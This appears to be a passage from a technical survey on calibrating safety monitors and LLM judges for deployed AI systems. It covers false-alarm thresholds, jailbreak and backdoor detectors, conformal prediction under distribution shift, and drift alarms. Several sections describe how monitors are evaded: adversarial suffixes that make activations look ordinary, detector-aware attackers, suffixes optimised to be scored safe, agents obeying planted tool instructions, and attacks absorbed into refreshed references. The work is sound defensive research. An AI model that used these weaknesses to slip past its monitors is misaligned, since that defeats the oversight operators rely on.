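Sensitivity matters less here than specificity. Most conversations are harmless, so a small error in specificity greatly changes the expected number of false flags. Estimating sensitivity from 100 violations gives a range of only 8.5% to 10.4%.

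The operator can take advantage of this when choosing which cases to label. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels to make the confidence interval as narrow as possible. In this example, about five in six labels should go to harmless conversations. With 200 labels in total, the margin of error is then 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for an equal split.

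Extra labels do not help if harmless conversations change after the operator has measured the specificity. Suppose the judge starts flagging 12% of harmless conversations instead of 5%. If there were no violations, it would flag 12% of all conversations, and the formula with the old specificity would give a violation rate of 9.3%.

Prediction-powered inference instead starts with a random sample of current traffic that people have labelled. A refined version called PPI++ estimates the share of violations as

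θ = h + λ(p − p′),

where h is the share of the sample that people label as violations, p′ is the share of the sample that the judge flags, and p is the share of all traffic that it flags. The weight λ determines how much the judge affects the result. If people find violations in 9% of the sample, the judge flags 11% of the sample and 12% of all traffic, and λ is 0.6, the estimate is 9.6%. For a judge with no useful information, the best λ is close to zero, which leaves only the human labels.

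For the judge in this example, 1,000 random human labels alone give a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. With the same labels and unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ reduces the margin to about 1.3 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives about 2.0 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge.

Rogan–Gladen has a different advantage, because an operator can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for other models if the rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this reuse. The formula's denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is Youden's J, a measure of judge quality that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmless and harmful cases equally often. Dividing by J magnifies errors in the flag rate, so a one-point error becomes 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and ten points when J is 0.1.

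Fiedler had two judges grade exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.094 on Gemma's answers and 0.382 on Qwen's. The interval for Gemma included zero, so the judge may have been unable to tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using one set of error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. In mathematics, the judges performed more similarly on the two models, and the estimates were more reliable.

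Fiedler simulated two models with a true difference of five points, keeping J at 0.3 for the first and gradually raising it for the second. When J was 0.3 higher for the second model than for the first, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction was further from the truth than the judge's raw scores. PPI++ stayed fairly accurate because it used separate labels for each model. Fiedler recommends measuring J for every model before sharing error rates, but this requires labelled answers from each model, so sharing saves less labelling.

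## Tests on real user prompts and agent tasks

A monitor's false-alarm rate can differ between groups of users, just as a judge's error rates can differ between models. Several 2026 studies measured this by setting a threshold on one collection of harmless cases and counting false alarms on another, such as prompts from real chatbot users or new tasks for an AI agent. The false-alarm rate on the second collection was often two to five times the limit the threshold was set to meet.

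### From curated instructions to chatbot users

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They tried five detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna):

- MTK and a linear probe, both introduced earlier, share a reference set of 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe compares the new prompt's gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would change the model's weights, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
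- HiddenDetect measures how closely the prompt's activations point in a direction associated with refusals.
- Windowed perplexity reads only the text and looks for stretches that a language model finds improbable.

The attacks came from the twelve jailbreak families in MTK's public release. The families include adversarial suffixes, translation into Zulu, requests split into smaller parts, and persuasive rewrites by another language model.

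*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MTK and reported that it caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 at a 5% false-alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues got a similar result when they set the threshold on 200 of Dolly's curated instructions. MTK caught 92.9% of the attacks in one family, nanoGCG, and flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues could not copy the original procedure exactly, because the released code leaves out the step that sets the threshold.

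They then applied the Dolly thresholds to 500 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that people had typed into a chatbot.

| Detector | False alarms on ToxicChat across the four models (limit 5%) |
|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% |

Only one of the 20 combinations of detector and model, HiddenDetect on Mistral, stayed within the limit, and it caught 3.7% of attacks at the same threshold. The other 19 exceeded the limit again on 500 prompts from WildChat.

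Chance explains little of this. If Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were interchangeable, a threshold set on 200 prompts would give a measured rate above about 9% only one time in 20, but 16 of the 20 combinations were above 9% on ToxicChat. Hidden attacks among the supposedly harmless prompts do not seem to explain it either, because the rates barely changed when the researchers removed WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak.

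Thresholds set on ToxicChat did much better on real users' prompts, even after the researchers cut that calibration set from about 1,000 prompts to the size of the Dolly set. The improvement therefore came from the kind of data, not the amount. With 200 prompts and a 5% limit, chance typically moves the false-alarm rate by about 1.5 percentage points, far too little to raise it to 27%. The researchers ran the same-size comparison only for MTK.

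For MTK and the linear probe, part of the problem is that the reference set contains 300 other Dolly prompts. A new Dolly prompt resembles these more than a typical user's prompt does, so it gets a lower score and lowers the threshold. An operator who splits one dataset into reference and calibration sets could cause the same problem, even if the sets share no prompts. But windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and still exceeded the limit on every model, so this similarity cannot be the whole explanation.

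### What recalibration costs

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate close to 5%, but the detectors also caught fewer attacks. The table shows average detection across the twelve families for two of the detectors.

| Model | Linear probe, Dolly threshold | Linear probe, ToxicChat threshold | GradSafe, Dolly threshold | GradSafe, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
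| Llama-2 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% | 74.4% | 41.0% |

The higher detection rates had depended on a threshold that would have flagged up to 30% of real users' harmless prompts. The detectors had not become worse at ranking attacks above harmless prompts.

After recalibration, MTK caught between 55.4% and 74.2% of attacks, depending on the model. With a 1% limit, it caught between 12.5% and 36.9%. The best internal detector at that limit was the linear probe on Llama-3, which caught 41.6%.

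Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack and the model. With the 5% limit, MTK caught 93.6% of AutoDAN attacks on Llama-2 but 10.8% on Mistral. It caught only 3.4% of Zulu prompts on Llama-2, despite an AUROC of 0.902 for that family. Of the 16 pairings of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%.

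When an attack family's scores cluster just below the threshold, a small change in the threshold can decide whether the monitor catches nearly all of the attacks or almost none. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. That 2.2-point gap is not much more than the typical variation from a 200-prompt calibration set, so an operator could get either result depending on which prompts were in the set.

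The SAA prompts in MTK's release all pair the same request with different suffixes, so the low detection might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore attached the released suffixes to 850 different harmful requests. MTK caught 11.2% of the resulting prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, compared with 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests without suffixes.

Windowed perplexity, the crudest detector, caught every SAA attack on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, even with a 1% limit, because the attack suffixes look strange as text, although they make the activations look ordinary. But its average detection rate across all twelve attack families was only 12% to 25% at the 5% limit, because most of the other attacks are fluent prose.

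### Changing the reference prompts

The failures on SAA depended partly on which malicious prompts MTK had for comparison. At each layer, MTK finds the k harmless reference prompts nearest to the new prompt and calculates

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + mₖ)/k,

where mⱼ is the number of malicious reference prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. This is the average rank of those harmless prompts. Suppose k is 2, with one malicious prompt ahead of the first harmless prompt and three ahead of the second. The harmless prompts are then in second and fifth place, and r is 3.5. An outlier detector trained on harmless prompts flags any new prompt whose sequence of r values is unusual.

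A new set of malicious references can therefore change the score of every prompt. The 200-prompt swaps described earlier for Llama-3 had more mixed results on the other models. Each cell in the table shows detection of SAA attacks first, then average detection of the other eleven families, both after recalibration to a 5% limit.

| Model | Original references | 200 ordinary replacements | 200 SAA-style replacements |
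|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA-style references lowered detection of the other families by six or seven points, while ordinary replacements made almost no difference. On Llama-2, ordinary replacements lowered it just as much, so the loss there may not be due to SAA. On Mistral, the swap reduced detection of SAA attacks and nearly eliminated detection of the other families. Before the swap, SAA prompts on Mistral had more malicious references nearby than harmless prompts did, while the other three models showed the reverse, so the same change to the references may affect Mistral differently. An operator would have to test a new reference set on every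 known attack family and every model it serves.

Even the random choice of reference prompts can matter. When only MTK's references for Mistral were redrawn, detection of SAA attacks ranged from 0% to 100%. AUROC averaged over all the families varied comparatively little across MTK's random seeds, which determine the reference set along with other random choices. The seeds in MTK's release ranked first among about 50 on three of the models and second on the other. The published figures are therefore probably close to the best MTK can do, and an operator who draws a new reference set should expect somewhat lower performance.

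### Differences between real sources

Calibrating a monitor on real users' prompts is not enough if it will be used with a different group of users. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log of chatbot conversations. A larger WildChat sample would not have helped, because with 10,000 calibration messages, chance typically moves the false-alarm rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

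Karne filtered both logs the same way, but 79% of the LMSYS messages were in English, compared with 46% of the WildChat messages. More than a quarter of the LMSYS messages also had personal information replaced with markers. Either difference might have affected the scores.

Thresholds that held false alarms to 1% on LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts. Karne tested thresholds set on each dataset against 344 harmful requests that the model Gemma-4-31B refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. One monitor, Qwen3Guard, missed 245 of them with its WildChat threshold and 330 with its LMSYS threshold. Another, WildGuard, missed 177 and 258. An operator who uses one threshold for both groups of users has to accept either too many false alarms on LMSYS prompts or more missed harmful requests than necessary on WildChat prompts.

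A change of task can have the same effect as a change of users. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoors using a technique that many services already use to speed up their models. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, its output usually differs from the draft model's proposals, so the large model accepts fewer tokens. SpecGuard raises an alarm when the acceptance rate is far from its average on clean traffic.

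That average depends on the task. It was about 0.68 for summaries of news articles and 0.83 for school mathematics problems, where the next word is easier to predict. If an operator calibrated on mathematics and set the alarm to go off below 0.70, an ordinary summary would raise a false alarm. A threshold low enough for summaries would make a backdoor easier to miss on mathematics.

The ranking was more reliable than the threshold. AUROC was at least 0.965 for chat, mathematics and code, and 0.874 for summaries. It was 0.969 when Wen and colleagues mixed all four tasks and used a single score. They conclude that the operator should keep the same detector and recalibrate on representative traffic. They did not report how many false alarms a threshold set on one task would cause on another.

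In a smaller test on email filtering, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, set a BERT classifier's threshold to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails from Enron. The classifier then flagged 2.1% of 801 legitimate emails from another collection, SpamAssassin. With a threshold set on SpamAssassin's own emails, it flagged 1.1%. The difference is about eight emails and could be partly chance.

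GPT-4o gave clearer evidence in the opposite direction. It flagged 1.7% of 3,110 Enron emails (about 53) with a threshold set on SpamAssassin emails, and 0.1% (about three) with one set on Enron emails. Claude Sonnet 4's false-alarm rates were the same whichever source set the threshold. Both results may be because the two models used only 10 or 11 different scores for all the emails. A threshold can then only fall between two of those scores, so changing the source either has no effect or changes the outcome for all the emails that share a score.

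Some detectors for long conversations also kept their false-alarm rates down on new data. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested thresholds from a purpose-built benchmark on about 1,000 ordinary conversations. One detector flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of these conversations, depending on the version of the benchmark. A variant trained to ignore the surface style of different kinds of conversation flagged none.

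Operators may find very little closely matched calibration data. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tests text monitors on instructions to robots and recalibrates each monitor to flag exactly one of 71 harmless robot instructions. The threshold then depends on the one or two highest-scoring instructions. Even if future instructions come from the same source, there is at least a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 4%. The 71 instructions are the right kind of data, but there are too few of them for a strict limit on false alarms.

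More matched data cannot help if the monitor gives harmful and harmless cases similar scores. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) studies activation probes with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test. At its existing threshold, each probe falsely flagged between 48 and 69 of 70 harmless requests that were closely matched to harmful ones. Choosing new thresholds from matched pairs still left error rates of 23% to 33%.

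### Four tests of alarm policies

Gao examined monitors in four settings and found that they failed for different reasons. The first setting uses the high-stakes conversations collected by McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, the monitor predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. The third is AgentDojo, described earlier, in which an agent may obey instructions planted in a tool's output. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task.

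Gao counted calibration data in independent units, such as whole tasks, and required 95% confidence that each threshold met its limit. The table shows results for the main activation probe in each setting.

| Setting | Harmless calibration units | FPR / TPR with a 5% limit | FPR / TPR with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusal prediction | 372 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
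| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

The ST-WebAgentBench test runs alone produced 2,237 scores, but the calibration set contained only 23 independent harmless task templates. That was too few, and the probe's AUROC of 0.874 could not make up for the shortage.

Too few units can also affect a monitor that does have a threshold. With 69 harmless conversations, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest calibration score to meet the 5% false-alarm limit. This helps explain why the actual false-alarm rate was only 1.0% and the probe caught half of the high-stakes conversations.

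Refusal prediction had plenty of calibration data, but the probe did not separate refusals from non-refusals well enough at low false-alarm rates. Gao also tried a looser threshold, without the 95% confidence requirement. At a nominal 5% false-alarm limit, the probe still caught only 74.8% of refusals, so more calibration data would have helped little. About a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, but detection was similar on the rest, at 70.7%.

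In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal monitor to perform well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Compared with the original monitor, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A version designed for 5% did worse than the original, so the method is not reliable. Still, the 10% result shows that the monitor with the highest AUROC may not be the best one at an operator's false-alarm limit.

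Separation was much worse on AgentDojo. With the 5% limit on false alarms, the main probe caught two of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions at least once. The probe described earlier that averages activations over the whole request caught none. Its AUROC of 0.922 was measured on individual attempts, but the alarm threshold applied to cases of up to ten attempts. A harmless case counted as a false alarm if any of its attempts exceeded the threshold, so the threshold had to be above the highest score in nearly every harmless case.

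The threshold also transferred poorly on AgentDojo. For the 10% limit, Gao set it at the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should have kept the false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On new tasks from the same benchmark, the main probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%. A monitor that used only the visible text and one that combined text with activations each raised 15 false alarms (20.0%), so the problem was not specific to activations.

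This failure to transfer depended on how many attempts were counted per case. When Gao recalculated the text monitor's results with one attempt per case, the false-alarm rate was 8.8%, within the 10% limit. It was 12.7% with three attempts, 12.1% with five and 20.0% with ten. The rate may therefore not double for an operator whose agent tries each task once. However, Gao made these comparisons after seeing the main result, and the one-attempt version had only 34 harmless test cases.

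The samples were small in other ways too. With 14 false alarms in 75 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 10.6% to 29.3%. At the 5% limit, the text monitor's two false alarms and all the correct detections were in one group of tasks, which involved the messaging service Slack. The AgentDojo test covered one attack and one 7-billion-parameter agent model. Gao does not claim that activation monitors fail in general. Adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% limit by 26 points for high-stakes conversations and by 11 points for refusals, but did not help on AgentDojo.

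### Labels, attackers and missing false alarms

Public chat logs only approximate the traffic of a particular service. WildChat and LMSYS both record people using general chatbots, yet thresholds did not transfer well between them. Traffic from a coding assistant or a medical service could differ more from either log than the two logs differ from each other.

WildChat's "harmless" labels were assigned automatically, so some apparent false alarms may be correct detections. Removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers would miss subtler attempts at misuse.

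A monitor's average detection rate over all harmful requests can overstate how much harm it prevents, because the model may refuse some of those requests anyway. Karne compared requests that Gemma-4-31B refused with those it answered. Among indirectly worded requests, the monitor Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused ones and 4% of the answered ones.

Tehabsim and colleagues did not test attackers who tried to evade the detector, but Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who knew how the detector worked. Against these attackers, HiddenDetect's detection rate fell almost to zero, but MTK still caught 85% of the attacks on Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues drew their harmless prompts from Dolly, so the 85% might also fall with a threshold suited to real users.

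Another problem for operators who collect their own harmless cases is that the easiest cases to confirm may be those the monitor already passes. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from agent monitors across four combinations of benchmark and monitor. Depending on the combination, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs. Correct and false alarms received similar scores, so a stricter threshold would not have separated them. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in deployment, where unsafe runs are rarer than in a benchmark.

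Yan and colleagues point out that confirmed-safe runs that did not trigger an alarm are poor examples of the safe runs that did. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of harmless runs, and the operator recalibrates it using only the harmless runs it passed. The new calibration set lacks the most suspicious 5%. A threshold that flags 5% of this set would therefore flag 9.75% of all harmless runs, which is the missing 5% plus 5% of the other 95%. To avoid this, the operator has to review some of the alarms and put the false ones back into the calibration set in the right proportion.

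## Guarantees, drift alarms and recalibration when inputs change

In the tests with ToxicChat, WildChat and LMSYS, a threshold set on one group's harmless prompts often raised too many false alarms on another's. Statistical theory can bound the increase in false alarms if the operator knows how much harmless inputs have changed. But the operator usually has only unlabelled traffic, in which a new harmless use and a new attack can look the same.

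### How far the false-alarm rate can rise

The total variation distance between two distributions caps the difference in the probability of any event, including an alarm. If the distance between old and new harmless inputs is d,

new FPR ≤ old limit + d.

With a 1% limit and a distance of 0.05, the new FPR can be as high as 6%. If 5% of harmless requests are of a new kind and all of them score above the threshold, the FPR is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 5.95%. If the new requests all score below the threshold, the FPR falls to 0.95%.

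Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound. They study prediction intervals, where a true value outside the interval corresponds to a false alarm. Each calibration case i gets a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the error rate exceeds its limit by at most

(sum of wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. This allows dependent cases, and every calibration case can come from a different distribution. The extra generality makes the bound looser. For independent cases whose distributions are 0.05 apart, dᵢ can be as high as 0.0975, which turns a 1% limit into about 10.7% instead of 6%.

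The weights let an operator count recent cases more heavily, which helps if traffic drifts gradually. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of Barber and colleagues' weighted intervals stayed close to it.

But discounting old cases reduces the effective amount of calibration data. Suppose the latest calibration case has a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. However many cases the operator collects, the weights add up to less than 99, so no p-value can be as low as 1% and a monitor with a 1% limit never raises an alarm. With 0.995 instead of 0.99, alarms become possible after 138 cases. At that setting, if harmless traffic drifts by a distance of ε with each case, the bound on the excess is about 398ε, so guaranteeing an excess below one percentage point requires a drift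 of less than 0.000025 per case.

A tighter version of the bound uses the distance between the distributions of scores instead of inputs. If users switch from English to Spanish, the old and new inputs may hardly overlap, but the FPR will not change if the monitor scores both languages alike. For a monitor with a single threshold, the FPR can change by at most the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new harmless scores.

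Even that gap takes a lot of data to measure. Under a standard inequality, estimating one score distribution to within 0.01 at every score with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 harmless cases. An operator who can label current harmless cases needs only 299 to certify a new threshold at a 1% limit. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding the risk than for certifying a monitor.

### Reweighting old calibration cases

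An operator can also try to correct for the change. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by how many times as common that kind of input is in the new traffic as in the old. If coding questions have grown from 10% to 20% of harmless traffic, each coding question in the calibration set gets a weight of 2. For a monitor, the p-value of a new case with weight w becomes

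p = (w + total weight of calibration cases scoring at least as high) / (w + total weight of all calibration cases).

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

The guarantee requires correct weights and a calibration set that covers every kind of input in the new traffic. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on aerofoil noise measurements, with a 90% coverage target. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of cases from the original distribution but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. With exact weights, coverage returned to 90.8% but varied more from trial to trial.

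It varied more because weighting reduces the amount of useful data. A common approximation for what remains is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If only 50 of 1,000 calibration cases resemble the new traffic and the rest have weights near zero, the effective sample size is close to 50. The smallest possible p-value for a typical new case is then about 1/51, or 2%, so a monitor with a 1% limit can't raise an alarm. With the same 5% overlap, the operator would need about 1,980 calibration cases to have 99 useful ones, and about 5,980 to have the 299 required for 95% confidence.

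Weighting can also hide a surge of attacks, because a new case's own weight appears in the numerator of its p-value. If 1,000 calibration cases have an average weight of 1, a new case with a weight above about 10.1 cannot have a p-value of 1% or less, whatever its score. Inputs that have become more than about ten times as common therefore never raise an alarm at that threshold. If an operator estimates the weights from unlabelled traffic, the attacks in a campaign could receive weights this high and go undetected.

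### Adjusting the limit after every decision

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that requires no estimate of the change in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It adjusts a working limit, αₜ, after each decision. Applied to a monitor's harmless cases, with a target of α and a step size of γ, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the case raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With a 1% target and a step size of 0.005, each false alarm lowers the working limit by 0.495 percentage points, and each harmless case that passes raises it by 0.005 points.

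The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of data. When the working limit reaches zero or below, the monitor raises no alarms, so the limit rises again and never falls below −γ. Summing the updates then shows that T harmless cases produce at most αT + 1 + α₁/γ false alarms, where α₁ is the starting limit. If the limit starts at 1%, that is at most 13 false alarms in the first 1,000 harmless cases, three more than the target.

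A monitor can meet this average and still be useless for long periods. Three false alarms in quick succession lower the working limit from 1% to below zero. The monitor then passes everything, including attacks, until at least 97 more harmless cases have gone by. A long-run rate of 1% would also permit a monitor that flags nothing for 99 hours and everything for the next hour. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes the guarantee as weaker.

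Gibbs and Candès also had a result for shorter periods, but it assumed that the size of the shift was known, the data came from a hidden Markov model and nobody refitted the prediction model. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds short-term errors without these assumptions, all of which it describes as unrealistic. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), shrinking the threshold's update steps at a suitable rate keeps the long-run guarantee and lets the threshold settle when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

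All these methods need the true answer after each decision. Someone forecasting electricity demand soon learns the actual demand, but the operator of a monitor may never find out whether a conversation was harmful. If attacks are rare, the operator could review every alarm and assume that everything else was harmless. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the operator would review about 10,000 alarms per million messages and have to finish each review before the next decision. This would keep false alarms under control, but the operator would learn nothing about the attacks that the monitor missed.

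### How drift alarms work

A drift alarm is meant only to detect that inputs have changed. The operator freezes a set of trusted scores as a reference and compares recent scores with it. If the reference were continually updated with recent scores, a slow change might never produce a visible gap.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, a common way to compare two samples, measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 10% of the reference scores and 40% of the recent scores are above 0.3, the gap is at least 0.3. With 100 scores in each sample, a gap of about 0.19 or more occurs by chance one time in 20, so a change in less than a fifth of the traffic is hard to detect in a single comparison.

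Another option is a test martingale, which uses the conformal p-values to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The test starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each case, for example by 0.3 × p^(−0.7), where p is that case's p-value. A p-value of 0.5 roughly halves the money, while a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. If nothing has changed and each p-value is uniform given the earlier ones, the average multiplier is 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%, however long the test runs. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row would take it from one unit to 57.

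P-values that share one frozen reference set depend on each other, so they do not fully satisfy the condition behind the limit on false alarms. Over a long deployment, the drift alarm's running score could grow even though nothing had changed.

### Alarms on safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested drift alarms on four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness. Each of the 800 test streams began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts from another source, most of them harmful. The first 100 or 200 scores served as the frozen reference for a KS test. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the test on 50 harmless streams and took the 97th percentile of each stream's highest reading.

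Every stream eventually triggered an alarm. In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm came after the switch and a matching harmless stream triggered none. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 scores and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table shows the delay for three of the five changes, averaged over both window sizes.

| Classifier | Delay, paraphrased harmful prompts | Delay, harmful prompts in Singlish | Delay, adversarial suffixes | Harmless streams with a false alarm |
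|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 37 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 8.0% |

The false-alarm rates are per stream of 500 prompts. If streams were independent, even a 2% rate would mean about 40 false drift alarms per million prompts.

These short delays depend on an abrupt switch from harmless to mostly harmful traffic. In another test on DeBERTa, paraphrased harmful prompts entered gradually until they made up 30% of the stream. The KS test detected the change in four of ten streams with a reference of 100 scores, and in all ten with 500. The larger reference did better because it was less noisy and allowed a lower alarm threshold.

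Rarer attacks take longer to detect. In a simulation with a constant share of shifted prompts, the KS test needed a share of 20% to detect the shift in at least 80% of streams. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to detect the shift. These results suggest that either test is unlikely to detect an attack that makes up one prompt in 10,000.

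Leong also tried a martingale with 500 reference scores. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless streams for every classifier, without separate tuning. But those streams reused the reference scores, so the rate on new harmless prompts could be higher. The martingale detected every change for the two smaller classifiers but only 57% to 77% of changes for the two larger ones.

An attack that fools the classifier may not trigger a drift alarm. When Leong streamed 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to make DeBERTa score them as safe, the alarm on DeBERTa's own scores missed them in 38 of 40 streams.

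Harmless variety in the inputs, by contrast, causes false alarms. On a mixture of ordinary instructions, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing was the main cause, even though Leong had already removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe. Setting the alarm threshold on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

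In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) describe an even larger effect in a simulated decision-making system. They ran it at three levels of demand and divided the fault-free data into 45 partitions. A drift detector raised an alarm on 29 of them, which looks like a false-alarm rate of 64%. But its reference came from the middle level of demand. It raised no alarms on the 15 partitions from that level, compared with 15 of 15 at the lower level and 14 of 15 at the higher one. (Zero out of 15 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.)

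Zhu and Chang therefore treat an alarm as a signal to refresh the reference, not as evidence of a fault. They did not find out whether refreshing helps, because their test rebuilt the reference from the same data as before.

### Adapting after an alarm

Leong tested automatically reweighting 300 calibration cases after an alarm. The weights came from a simple model trained to tell old prompts from new ones, using between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt. For three of the four classifiers, this model had so many numbers that it separated the two groups perfectly. Every calibration case therefore counted as irrelevant to the new traffic and received the minimum weight Leong allowed.

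Equal weights amount to almost no reweighting, but they give the highest possible effective sample size, 300 out of 300, so an operator who checked only that figure would think the method was working well. On one of the classifiers, the model separated two random halves of the same harmless data with 94% accuracy on its training cases, but did no better than chance on new ones.

On a set of real jailbreaks, compressing each prompt to 32 numbers brought the two larger classifiers close to the 90% target. The share of examples whose true label was among those the system returned as possible rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. After compression, Llama Guard's effective sample size was only 19.6, which is enough for a 10% error limit but far too small for 1%.

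All the calibration cases were harmless and all the new examples were harmful, so these figures measure whether the system still included "harmful" among the possible labels, not how often it raised false alarms. The test also broke weighted conformal prediction's assumption that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same when the mix of inputs changes.

### When the reference absorbs attacks

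The detector in Zhu and Chang's simulator and the alarms in Leong's tests both correctly signalled a change. The change was harmless in the simulator, but in most of Leong's streams it was an influx of harmful prompts. An operator could not have used unlabelled scores to distinguish the harmless change from the harmful ones. This is the novelty objection applied to a whole stream instead of a single case.

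An operator who refreshes the reference from live traffic assumes that any change in the traffic is harmless. Suppose the operator resets the threshold every week so that 1% of the previous week's traffic would exceed it. If attacks grow to a steady 4% of traffic, the monitor can catch at most a quarter of them, and the number of alarms will look normal. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments with harmless drift, but an operator who uses one needs some other way to keep attacks out of it.

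Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested what happens over several rounds of attack and repair. Their monitor uses Llama Guard 3's internal state to estimate the probability that each of that model's verdicts is wrong under the operator's policy. An alarm goes off when doubtful verdicts become more common than in a baseline run of 2,000 items. The researchers could ensure that this baseline was free of drift because they assembled the stream themselves, but an operator would have to establish this another way.

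After the baseline, material from a new category of harm rose steadily from zero to 30% of traffic over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material had reached 11.5% of traffic and about 420 items of it had arrived. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 clean runs. A KS test on the classifier's scores also detected the new material in all 100 runs, typically when it had reached 13.4% of traffic, and raised no false alarms in the same 90 clean runs. Those 90 runs all reused one underlying stream, so they are weaker evidence than 90 separate streams would be.

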